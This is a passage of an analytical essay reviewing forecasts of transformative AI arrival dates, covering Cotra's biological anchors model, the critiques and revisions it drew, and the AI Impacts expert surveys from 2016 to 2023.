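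The full model also replaces the single target of $10^{35}$ with a probability distribution. For each year, it gives the probability that the affordable computation exceeds the requirement. The model can therefore give a median around 2050 and still leave about a 20% chance that TAI won't arrive this century.

### The dates the model gave

Sources cite different medians for the same forecast of TAI. Epoch AI's guide puts the median at 2052. The forecaster Peter Wildeford read 2053 from Cotra's spreadsheet, and Alexander also uses that figure. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, while Karnofsky's summary gives roughly 50% by 2055. The report gave an 18% probability of TAI by 2036, which Cotra later quoted as about 15%.

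Cotra also gave the most conservative and most aggressive answers that seemed defensible, which Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, set beside the best guess:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The outer columns show how far Cotra thought a reasonable person could move the inputs, and the resulting medians are 50 years apart. Wildeford pointed out in a comment on their post that these columns are not a formal confidence interval.

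The model forecasts when the computation becomes affordable, which may differ from when TAI arrives. Cotra thought it overestimated the probability of TAI in the few years after 2020, because data, testing or regulation could hold developers back even if they could pay for the chips. Cotra also thought it underestimated the probability of TAI by the 2070s, because somebody would probably have found another route by then.

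### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue arguing that the method was unsound no matter how carefully Cotra had chosen the inputs. Yudkowsky reasoned that brains and AIs use computation differently, so how much one uses is a poor guide to how much the other needs. He also expected the first AGI to come from a method very different from the one in the report, perhaps with large components that weren't neural networks, so the report's parameters might not describe it.

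Yudkowsky also cited the record of earlier attempts. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast human-level machines for 2010–2020. Under Platt's law, a half-joking rule, people always forecast strong AI for thirty years ahead, and the 2020 report's median of 2050 fits this exactly.

Karnofsky defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He argued that Cotra had not assumed deep learning would produce TAI. In his view, training a giant model is one possible and very expensive route, and by the time people can afford it, somebody may already have found a cheaper one. He therefore treated the report's date as a soft upper bound. He had made the same case on his blog, Cold Takes, where he described the approach as bounding rather than pinpointing.

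Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. The expensive route gives an upper bound only if it works, and he suspected that a brain-sized GPT would stall "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT was a strong contender. Results so far favour Karnofsky, because large neural networks descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond it. But developers have also added other training methods, so nobody has run the exact experiment Yudkowsky described.

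On Platt's law, Karnofsky replied that the real trend in past forecasts would predict a longer wait than 30 years. He also doubted that the report's method automatically leads people to a 30-year forecast, because his own median was 40 years away and several people he knew had read the same analysis and expected TAI within 15. He added that Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010–2020 would look impressive if AI arrived anywhere near the dates Yudkowsky seemed to expect, between 2025 and 2040.

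The upper-bound defence justifies the method better than it justifies the median. Cotra listed reasons why the probabilities might be too low, but weighed them against other considerations, recommended reading the output as "a rough central estimate", and adopted 2050 as a personal median. If TAI arrives in 2030, 2050 will have been an upper bound, but the arrival will still surprise a forecaster who gave even odds of waiting until 2050 or later.

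Alexander and his critics disagree about whether Yudkowsky's paradigm shift has happened. The best candidate is the reasoning models of 2024, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning and which use extra computation while answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of AI capabilities to April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration in the length of tasks that AI can complete, dated to October 2024. Critics think the reasoning models are what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they changed what developers get from their computation. Alexander considers the change too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude, and more an extension of deep learning than a replacement for it.

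Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with a different argument. If deep learning needed until the 2050s to produce AGI, many clever people would have decades to find something better, so AGI should come earlier either way. That reasoning pointed in the right direction, and Yudkowsky didn't need to know which route would work.

### Davidson's extension

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in a 2023 model, in which partly capable systems take over some of the work of designing chips and algorithms. This speeds up progress, and the next systems can take over more of the work. The promise of large profits attracts more investment throughout.

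The model measures progress in effective compute. Davidson's central estimate was that full automation would take $10^{36}$ FLOP using 2022 algorithms, and that AI would be able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, with about four orders of magnitude less. If effective compute grew at a steady 2.5× a year, closing that gap would take ten years. With the feedback, it takes about three, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

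This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Some accounts give a date around 2040 instead, because the default scenario in the interactive version reaches full automation then. Davidson's model also changed the milestone from Cotra's TAI, whose definition depends on economic growth, to AI that could profitably do any task people did in 2020, given up to a year of engineering work.

The main reason AI has run ahead of the 2020 forecast so far must lie in the ordinary inputs. Feedback from AI self-improvement can't explain it because, as Alexander wrote in February 2026, self-improvement had barely begun to have effects.

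### Checking the inputs

John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025, and a year later Alexander applied the results to Cotra's model. Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and price, had not accounted for training runs getting longer, and "got killed on algorithmic progress".

The table below repeats the comparison using Cotra's own inputs, on the assumption that her rate of algorithmic progress also applies before 2025. It separates the years before and after 2025 because she expected very different growth in the two periods.

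| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI's measurements, as Crox used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest run | about 5× | about 1.9× | 4–5× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3× | about 1.3× | about 3× |
| Effective compute | about 7× | about 2.5× | about 12× |

Cotra's forecast for raw computation up to 2025 was very accurate. Cotra had to anticipate that companies would increase their spending on a training run from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions or more. Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost about $400 million, which is below Cotra's $1 billion but of the right order of magnitude.

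In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by the institute and Rose Hadshar, found that the superforecasters' near-term price and spending forecasts were already inaccurate by 2023, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Cotra's 2020 spending forecast was more accurate.

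Cotra's spending forecast has been close so far, but the slowdown it predicts after 2025 may not happen. If the largest runs keep growing at 4–5× a year instead of 1.9×, the spending input will turn out badly wrong too.

The table also casts doubt on Alexander's 3.6×, which he uses both for the measured growth in raw computation and for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. One of these uses is probably a mistake, since Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 7× a year at first and 2.5× later, and Crox gives 2.5× for Davidson's original model. Correcting it makes the forecasts look worse on long-run growth, because the actual gap is between 2.5× and 11× or 12×. It also makes the simple calculation give the right date, because growing by 12 orders of magnitude at 2.5× a year would take until 2050, whereas at 3.6× it would take until 2042.

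### Why one study of image classifiers misled the forecast

Cotra acknowledged having "spent the least time" on the algorithmic component of the forecast, which relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012, and recorded the computation used. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. Across all six, the computation required halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 68% a year.

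Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two or three years. Hernandez and Brown had measured progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark that many researchers were trying to improve on. Cotra reasoned that nobody could optimise directly for TAI, and that progress might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. The longer halving time lowered the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to around 30% a year. Epoch AI later measured a rate of around 200% a year for language models.

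The study was misleading because it measured progress against a fixed target, AlexNet's performance. That target had become easy to reach, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reach it with less compute. According to Alexander, later work found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Some improvements also hardly show up in a test like this one. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, does better than older designs at large scale but worse at small scale. Researchers who measure only how much compute a system needs to match a small model from 2012 will miss much of what makes the newest systems better.

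On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the shortfall came from the study, which gave 1.68× a year compared with Epoch AI's 3×, and the other 30% came from Cotra's adjustment of the study's figure to 1.3×. In the simplified model, using the study's figure unadjusted would have moved the date from 2050 to about 2044, and using 3× would have moved it to 2036.

This split bears on an argument in the comments under Astral Codex Ten's post. One commenter suspected that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance, and that if the algorithmic input had been correct, Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable, without meaning to deceive anyone. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom because only one relevant study existed, and that even an adjustment in the other direction would have left the date much too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's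 2022 revision had changed about five other things, so an earlier date had been possible from the start.

The numbers mostly support Alexander on this input. The discretionary part delayed the forecast by about six years and the study delayed it by about eight more, because each further increase in the growth rate brings the forecast forward by less. But he was wrong that no other study existed. Cotra cites an earlier one by Katja Grace, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), but chose not to examine it in detail. It would not have helped, since the halving times that a colleague took from it ranged from 13 to 36 months. Nobody can rule out that social pressure influenced the rest of the model, and the commenter admits that this is hard to test.

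Critics had noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist wrote that the apparently complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned in passing that the evidence on algorithms was thin. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had entered price trends and algorithmic progress as single values, when ranges would have better reflected the uncertainty. Ranges would have widened the forecast and given more probability to early dates. Hobbhahn's own version of the model, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, put the median date for the computation becoming available at 2036.

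The figure of 3× a year is uncertain because Epoch AI had few data points and couldn't fully separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities might be falling much faster. A commenter there thinks 60× is an overestimate but agrees that 3× is too low for that kind of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites work in which five well-known refinements to language models together gave less than a 1.5× gain. Despite these large disagreements, nobody involved argues for returning to 30% a year.

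### Whether the anchors did any work

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors hardly affected the forecast. He argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's date. He attributes this either to the method working as intended or to good luck.

The average lands near the medium-horizon anchor, but it is less clear whether this is a reason to trust the average. The anchors are rival theories of what AI requires, and at most one can be right, so there is less reason to expect their errors to balance than if each anchor were a noisy measurement of the same quantity. A critic can reasonably ask why anyone should trust the theory in the middle when the same procedure also produced an estimate based on the computing power of worms.

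A forecast that relies on only one anchor depends heavily on which one is used. The table applies the simplified model to each anchor's median, starting from $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Date at 2.5× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2034 |
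| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

The anchors' dates span 32 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, but only 12 years at the rate Alexander reports. At Alexander's rate, every anchor except the lifetime anchor gives a date between 2029 and 2037. The choice of anchor therefore mattered a good deal in 2020, but rapid growth has since made it matter less. The lifetime anchor's date has passed without TAI, which counts against that anchor, though it had only 5% of the weight.

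Alexander also argues that a horizon of seconds can't be enough for AGI because AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds, but this confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for useful feedback during training. Alexander cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task a trained model can complete. A model that learned from short exercises could still complete long tasks by chaining small steps, as in Karnofsky's essay example.

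Crox's recalculation is better evidence that the anchors matter. Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and cutting the computation required from $10^{36}$ FLOP to about $2\times10^{32}$ moved it to late 2028. Crox made the cut on the reasoning that the AI systems of 2024 could already do perhaps 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, so full automation was probably closer than Davidson had assumed. Crox's average over several scenarios was 2030. Alexander's summary, that Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030, leaves out the second change.

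The lower requirement is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which she gave only 15% of the weight. If Crox is right, the middle of the distribution was too high by two or three orders of magnitude, and correcting the growth rates isn't enough to reach 2030. But the 2.5% is a rough judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The estimate also depends on Davidson's assumption about how much more effective compute is needed to go from a small share of tasks to all of them, which nobody has been able to test.

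Other forecasters have kept Cotra's framework and replaced the anchors. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* called the report the best thing written on the subject, but argued that the computation requirement should be substantially lower. Epoch AI built a similar model, the Direct Approach, that estimates the requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationship between computation and performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default median for TAI, which also reflects newer data for the other inputs, was 2036.

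### Whether 2050 could still be right

The audit shows that an input was wrong, but not whether the date was wrong. Barnett's defence of 2050, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, relies on Cotra's definition of TAI requiring very fast economic growth. Cotra noted that most economists consider even 6% annual growth in the world economy implausible this century, and TAI requires far more.

Under that definition, AI could outperform people at most intellectual work for many years before TAI arrives, because the economy would still need factories, power stations and robots, which take time to build. Alexander's statement that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible concerns AGI, an easier milestone, so both of them could be right.

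The growth in effective compute makes 2050 harder to defend on the model's own terms. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7× a year until 2030, it will have covered more than ten of the simplified model's 12 orders of magnitude. For the rest to take until 2050, growth would then have to slow to about 20% a year for two decades. Crox expects a slowdown from around 2030, as training runs become too expensive and run short of electricity, but even in his conservative scenario, computation grows by 50% a year in the early 2030s, before counting improvements in algorithms.

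Someone who still expects TAI around 2050 therefore needs a reason other than the 2020 model's best guess. TAI might need far more than $10^{35}$ FLOP, in which case Cotra underestimated both the requirement and the growth, and the errors happened to cancel. Or sufficiently capable AI might arrive in the early 2030s but need 15 years or more before it could transform the physical economy. Cotra's model doesn't include this delay because it treats TAI as more or less available once somebody can afford to train it.

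## 2020 to 2022: safety forecasters move earlier while researchers stay near 2060

In the two years after the biological anchors report, Cotra's median date for TAI moved from 2050 to 2040. The reasons she ranked highest for the change were mostly about what TAI would require, and she ranked surprising AI progress near the bottom. In 2022, surveyed researchers put HLMI at 2059 or 2060, almost the same date as researchers gave in 2016 and 2019.

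### Forecasts from online communities

In August 2020 three members of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, asked other users to post probability distributions for "human-level AGI". *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* summarizes the 14 answers. Their average, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047, three years before Cotra's date. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

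The answers in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) show how people arrived at such different dates:

| Participant | Median | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher | 2034 | If five more orders of magnitude of computation are enough, AGI will probably come within about five years |
| Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher | 2046 | 25% chance that existing methods are enough, probably by 2037; otherwise breakthroughs could come at any time this century |
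| A participant who dated radical economic or scientific change | 2079 | Impressive demonstrations take a lot of work to turn into economic performance |
| A participant who required AI to beat every human at every task | After 2100 | 52% chance that it never happens |

Another participant, datscilly, started from a rule that needs no knowledge of AI at all: with 50% probability, things last twice as long as they already have. If the search for AGI has gone on for $T$ years, the chance that it succeeds within another $t$ years is

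$$P(t)=\frac{t}{t+T}$$

$T$, the number of years since the field began at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, was 64 in 2020. The rule gives a 25% chance by 2041 and a 50% chance by 2084. Datscilly then mixed this with another forecast, which assumed that current machine learning scales to AGI and had a 50% interval of 2028 to 2045.

The organisers had left "human-level AGI" undefined, which explains some of the spread. Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models and the hardware for them, took it to mean a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. His answer was "probably never", because he thought physical limits on chips ruled out such a system unless quantum computers worked. If AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would have been "pretty much in line" with Perez, and his answer would have moved to the 2040s.

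Several participants later posted new forecasts. By 2021 Kokotajlo's median was 2030. The participant who had forecast 2079 moved to about 2060. Another, who had first expected AGI after 2100 or never, later gave slightly better than even odds of AGI by 2053, explaining that asking about "any game" instead of "any task" had made human-level ability seem much closer. In March 2022 the same participant wrote of seeing a path to AGI by 2040. These revisions all moved toward earlier dates, but participants whose views hadn't changed had little reason to return to the thread.

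The thread's weighted average was also earlier than the forecast from Karnofsky, the best-known figure at Open Philanthropy. The average gave roughly a 30% chance of AGI by 2036. Karnofsky's forecast for TAI, which a participant copied into the thread for comparison, gave a 10% chance by that year and had a median of 2060.

Metaculus belongs to neither group, and its dates depended even more on the question. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists its medians on 31 October 2022 as 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The Metaculus forecast for transformative economic growth, closer to Cotra's definition of TAI, was far later and apparently unstable. One commenter on the LessWrong summary reported a median of 2093, and a reply reported that it had jumped to 2189 within a week.

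Samotsvety Forecasting, a small group whose members regularly forecast together, answered questions in 2022 for the FTX Foundation, then a funder of AI safety work. The foundation's definition of AGI required a transformation as profound as cheap AI fully replacing human labour. Eleven members' combined forecast gave this a 32% chance within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Their individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. In January 2023 the group gave a 31% chance by 2030 to an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The probability is almost the same and the deadline is about 12 years earlier, but the definition is different and ChatGPT had come out in between, so comparing the two forecasts can't show how far the group's views had moved.

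### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra gave these new probabilities for TAI, again with a warning that they were volatile:

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| Chance by 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median date | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The chance by 2036 more than doubled, while the chance by 2050 rose by only ten points.

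Readers noticed an odd curve in the new numbers, which imply a chance of about 2.5 percentage points a year until 2026, 1.25 points a year from then until 2030, more than 3 points a year in the 2030s, and 1 point a year in the 2040s. Commenters saw no good reason for the dip in the late 2020s, and one suggested moving the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% looked a bit high for 2026. She defended the slowdown in the 2040s, arguing that a boom in spending on computation can't continue for decades unless it produces TAI. A commenter called this fair but replied that such a sharp drop would require being very sure the boom would end right around 2040. The individual points are evidently less reliable than the overall shift towards earlier dates.

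### What changed Cotra's mind

Cotra listed seven reasons for the earlier dates, roughly in order of importance. The first was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning research would probably be enough, since AI that did this could speed up the development of AI that automates everything else.

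This is only partly a change of definition. In Cotra's example, a field needs ten more years of human work to build an AI scientist. If it suddenly gets AI developers that make progress ten times faster, it needs only one more year, so the old milestone also arrives nine years earlier. If Cotra was right about the acceleration, someone who kept the 2020 definition should have moved their date too, by almost as much.

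One commenter doubted the tenfold figure because researchers also need computation to run experiments, and replacing them with AI would not produce more chips. Much of the recent progress on benchmarks had come from applying fairly simple methods with enormous amounts of computation. If the speed-up were only twofold, the AI scientist in Cotra's example would arrive five years after the AI developers, so it would matter a great deal which of the two a forecast was for.

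The second and third reasons concern how much computation the training needs. In 2020 Cotra assumed that a transformative model must be able to learn new skills efficiently, as people do. Teaching this might require giving a model many examples of learning something difficult from scratch, and each example could take as long as a person needs to learn the skill. This raised her estimate of the training horizon to several hours or more. She had seen little evidence since then that this kind of training needed less computation than before, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. A model that writes code could be trained on short exercises, learn inefficiently, and still speed up AI research.

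Cotra therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor assumed that feedback came after about 32 subjective seconds on average, while a language model gets feedback after about one second. Training computation is proportional to this horizon, so training under the new anchor takes about 1/32 as much. In the simplified model with effective compute growing 2.5× a year, enough computation becomes available almost four years earlier.

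The other four reasons were:

- **Feedback from investment and automation:** Cotra now allowed for AI attracting investment and speeding up its own development, as in Davidson's later model.
- **No wall:** Deep learning had continued to improve with scale. Cotra had already given this an 80% chance of being enough for TAI, so it was only a modest update.
- **Surprising benchmarks:** Progress on some tests, notably in mathematics and general knowledge, had been faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra was unsure how much this should count and thought she might be giving it too little weight.
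- **A corrected starting point:** The 2020 report had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

Of the seven reasons, only the two about scaling and benchmarks are clearly news about AI since 2020. The correction to the price of computation fixed a mistake and shifts the simplified model's forecast by about two and a half years. The other four came mostly from thinking harder about what was already known. They can still be good reasons, since a forecaster who finds a flaw in an argument should change the conclusion. But most of the ten-year move was not a response to events that the surveyed researchers had seen and ignored.

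Cotra expressed the size of the update as a ratio of odds. For TAI by 2036, it was

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85}\approx 3$$

On this reading, everything Cotra had observed and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. This interpretation requires both forecasts to be about the same event. To the extent that she had lowered the threshold for what counts as TAI, some of the factor of three comes from the looser definition.

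None of Cotra's seven reasons for an earlier date was a new measurement of algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten later judged to be the model's main error. In 2022, a commenter who had heard that newer data suggested efficiency doubled every year asked whether Cotra still assumed it took two and a half years. The faster rate would also have moved Cotra's date earlier.

### Reasons for later dates, and social pressure

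Cotra thought the considerations pointing to later dates were much weaker. One was the 2022 Chinchilla result on how best to divide computation between a bigger model and more data. In the 2020 report, Cotra had assumed that the data needed grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. The Chinchilla result implied that it grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so training a model of a given size would take more data and computation than Cotra had assumed.

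Some commenters thought this argument pointed the wrong way. Chinchilla had found a cheaper way to reach a given level of performance, and nobody was obliged to use it. How could a better method make TAI more expensive? The answer depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra fixed the size of the model, using the brain as a guide, and for a fixed size the new rule demands more data. Someone who fixes the performance instead will expect TAI sooner. One commenter added that brains may be larger than they would need to be if experience were cheap, because an animal can't double its lifespan to get more data. A smaller model trained on more data might then match a person. (Another disagreed, since a model that needs so much data is a slow learner, and people are not.)

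Cotra was also surprised that companies had not done more to sell language models, which was another reason for later dates. She had expected assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, which removed this reason.

In her post, she described pressures on her forecast in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, which gave her a reason to revise too little. Other pressures pushed her toward earlier dates. Most of her friends believed in short timelines, and she had "constantly heard criticism" that her dates were too late but very little that they were too early, although she thought almost everyone outside her circle would have called them too early. She also spent far more time picturing worlds where AI moves fast than ones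 where it moves slowly. She couldn't say which pressure was stronger. But if other safety-affiliated forecasters were in the same position, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

### The 2022 survey: two years earlier or eight

AI Impacts ran its second large survey in the same summer. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and received 738 responses, some of them partial, between June 12 and August 3. According to its report, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were the same as in 2016, including the definition of HLMI. The 2016 survey is therefore a better comparison than the 2019 survey, for which Zhang and colleagues had reworded the definition.

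The aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 37 years. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) described this timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016.

| | 2016 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2061 | 2059 | 2 years earlier |
| Years remaining | 45 | 37 | 8 fewer |

Both descriptions are correct, because six of the eight years had passed between the surveys. Later publications give the 2022 median as 2060, which reduces the change in the date to one year. When AI Impacts presented its next survey, it wrote that the forecast had "only shifted about a year" between 2016 and 2022. It had earlier described almost the same result as a change of eight years, when it counted the years remaining instead of comparing forecast dates.

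By a rough estimate, researchers' views on when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive moved four or five years earlier between 2016 and 2022, although their median date moved only from 2061 to 2059 or 2060. A researcher who kept the same beliefs as in 2016, and learned only that HLMI had not arrived by 2022, would have given a later date. The 2016 curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so perhaps 6% by 2022. Once those early years are ruled out, the new median is the year when the old curve reached 53%. The curve rises by about one percentage point a year at that stage, so the median should have slipped to about 2064, which is four or five years later than the date researchers gave in 2022.

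That change is small compared with the framing effect, which appeared again in 2022. The aggregate date was 2051 among researchers who named years and 2068 among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates.

Researchers' median forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines can do every job, moved from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164. Their forecast for machines that can do every task moved slightly earlier. AI Impacts had not analysed the FAOL answers when it published the 2059 date, and warned that including them would probably make the overall forecast later. The claim that researchers stayed near 2060 therefore applies only to the question about tasks.

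Survey respondents also assessed an argument very close to the one behind Cotra's lower bar, that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A third thought the argument was probably right, a fifth thought the odds were about even, and just under half thought it was probably wrong. These proportions had hardly changed since 2016. Many researchers were open to the feedback loop, but it had not brought their date forward as it had Cotra's. One possible reason is that HLMI requires machines to do every task, so automating AI research early would not count as HLMI until machines could do everything else too.

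### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more deliberate method to study the same question. In a four-month tournament in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and related events. They worked first alone and then in teams, exchanged written arguments, and could revise their answers until October 31. The institute rewarded both forecasts and good explanations. Forecasts for distant years such as 2100 couldn't be checked in time to reward them, so for those questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

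The main question on timelines asked when one AI system would be able to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out;
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise;
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

| Group | Forecasters | Median date | 90% interval |
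|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| Experts on AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The superforecasters' date of 2060 matches the surveyed researchers' date for HLMI, but the tournament's milestone is much easier to reach because it requires no physical work and sets no limit on cost. By this comparison, the superforecasters were more sceptical than the researchers.

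The full group of experts included specialists in existential risk, nuclear weapons and biology, as well as nine AI experts. The AI experts' median of 2046 shouldn't yet go on either side of the comparison between safety-affiliated forecasters and surveyed researchers, because Hadshar does not say how many of the nine worked in AI safety or for organisations that safety funders supported. With a group this small, inviting two or three different people could also have moved the median by years.

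Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' median dates by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. Teams that forecast later dates argued that scaling might stop working, that training data might run out, and that past predictions of advanced AI had a poor record. Teams that forecast earlier dates pointed mainly to the speed of recent progress.

A follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023 asked about more demanding milestones. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or cause a comparable transformation, and only 3.8% to TAI, defined here as world output growing more than 15% in a year. Yet when the institute put their predictions about computing into Cotra's model, it produced about a 35% chance that training TAI would be affordable by 2070. The superforecasters evidently did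 not accept that affordable computation would lead to such growth.

Some of these answers also contradict one another. In the same survey, the AI experts' median was 15% for growth above 15% by 2070, but 5% for the same growth by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. If the same 23 experts answered both questions, at least some of them contradicted themselves. The tournament had more careful procedures than any of the surveys, and the follow-up had neither its rewards nor its discussions. Still, even practised forecasters and specialists seem to have had no stable estimate for an event this far away.

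## 2023 and 2024: surveyed researchers move their date thirteen years earlier

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the surveyed researchers' median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after hardly changing in the previous six years. The change is probably real, because their date for FAOL and their answers to both forms of the HLMI question also moved earlier. The year 2047 itself is much less certain, since Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the same survey's answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073.

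### The October 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey from October 5 to 24, 2023, and added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) to the two conferences it had used before. In all, 2,778 people took part, nearly four times as many as in 2022. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues combined the answers the same way as in earlier rounds.

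| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts first reported 2059 for HLMI in 2022, then got 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. The 2016 figure for FAOL was originally 2138.)

The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years earlier and is still later than it was in 2016. Researchers had not become much more confident that HLMI would arrive in the 2020s, and most of the probability they added falls in the 2030s and 2040s. In 2022 they gave HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and in 2023 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

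### Narrower milestones

The surveyed researchers also estimated when 39 specific tasks would become feasible for a leading laboratory. For 33 of them, the aggregate forecast was at least a 50% chance within ten years. Researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, and fine-tune a language model on its own.

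The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues lists the six tasks that researchers expected to take longer than ten years:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
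| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

According to AI Impacts, the forecast date for automating the job of an AI researcher moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved to about 2030. These changes were unusually large for the survey. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, 21 had their dates move earlier and 11 had them move later, and the average shift was one year.

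Much of the difference between the average one-year shift for the tasks and the 13-year shift for HLMI arises because researchers already expected the tasks sooner. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, a cut of 37%. The same proportional cut would shorten an eight-year wait for a task to five years, moving its date from 2030 to 2028. So researchers seem to have revised their HLMI forecasts somewhat more than their task forecasts, though nowhere near 13 times as much.

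The changes since 2016 are harder to explain. In 2023, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that were in the first survey. They also gave later dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers, but an earlier date for AI researchers. Yet their date for machines doing everything had moved 14 years earlier.

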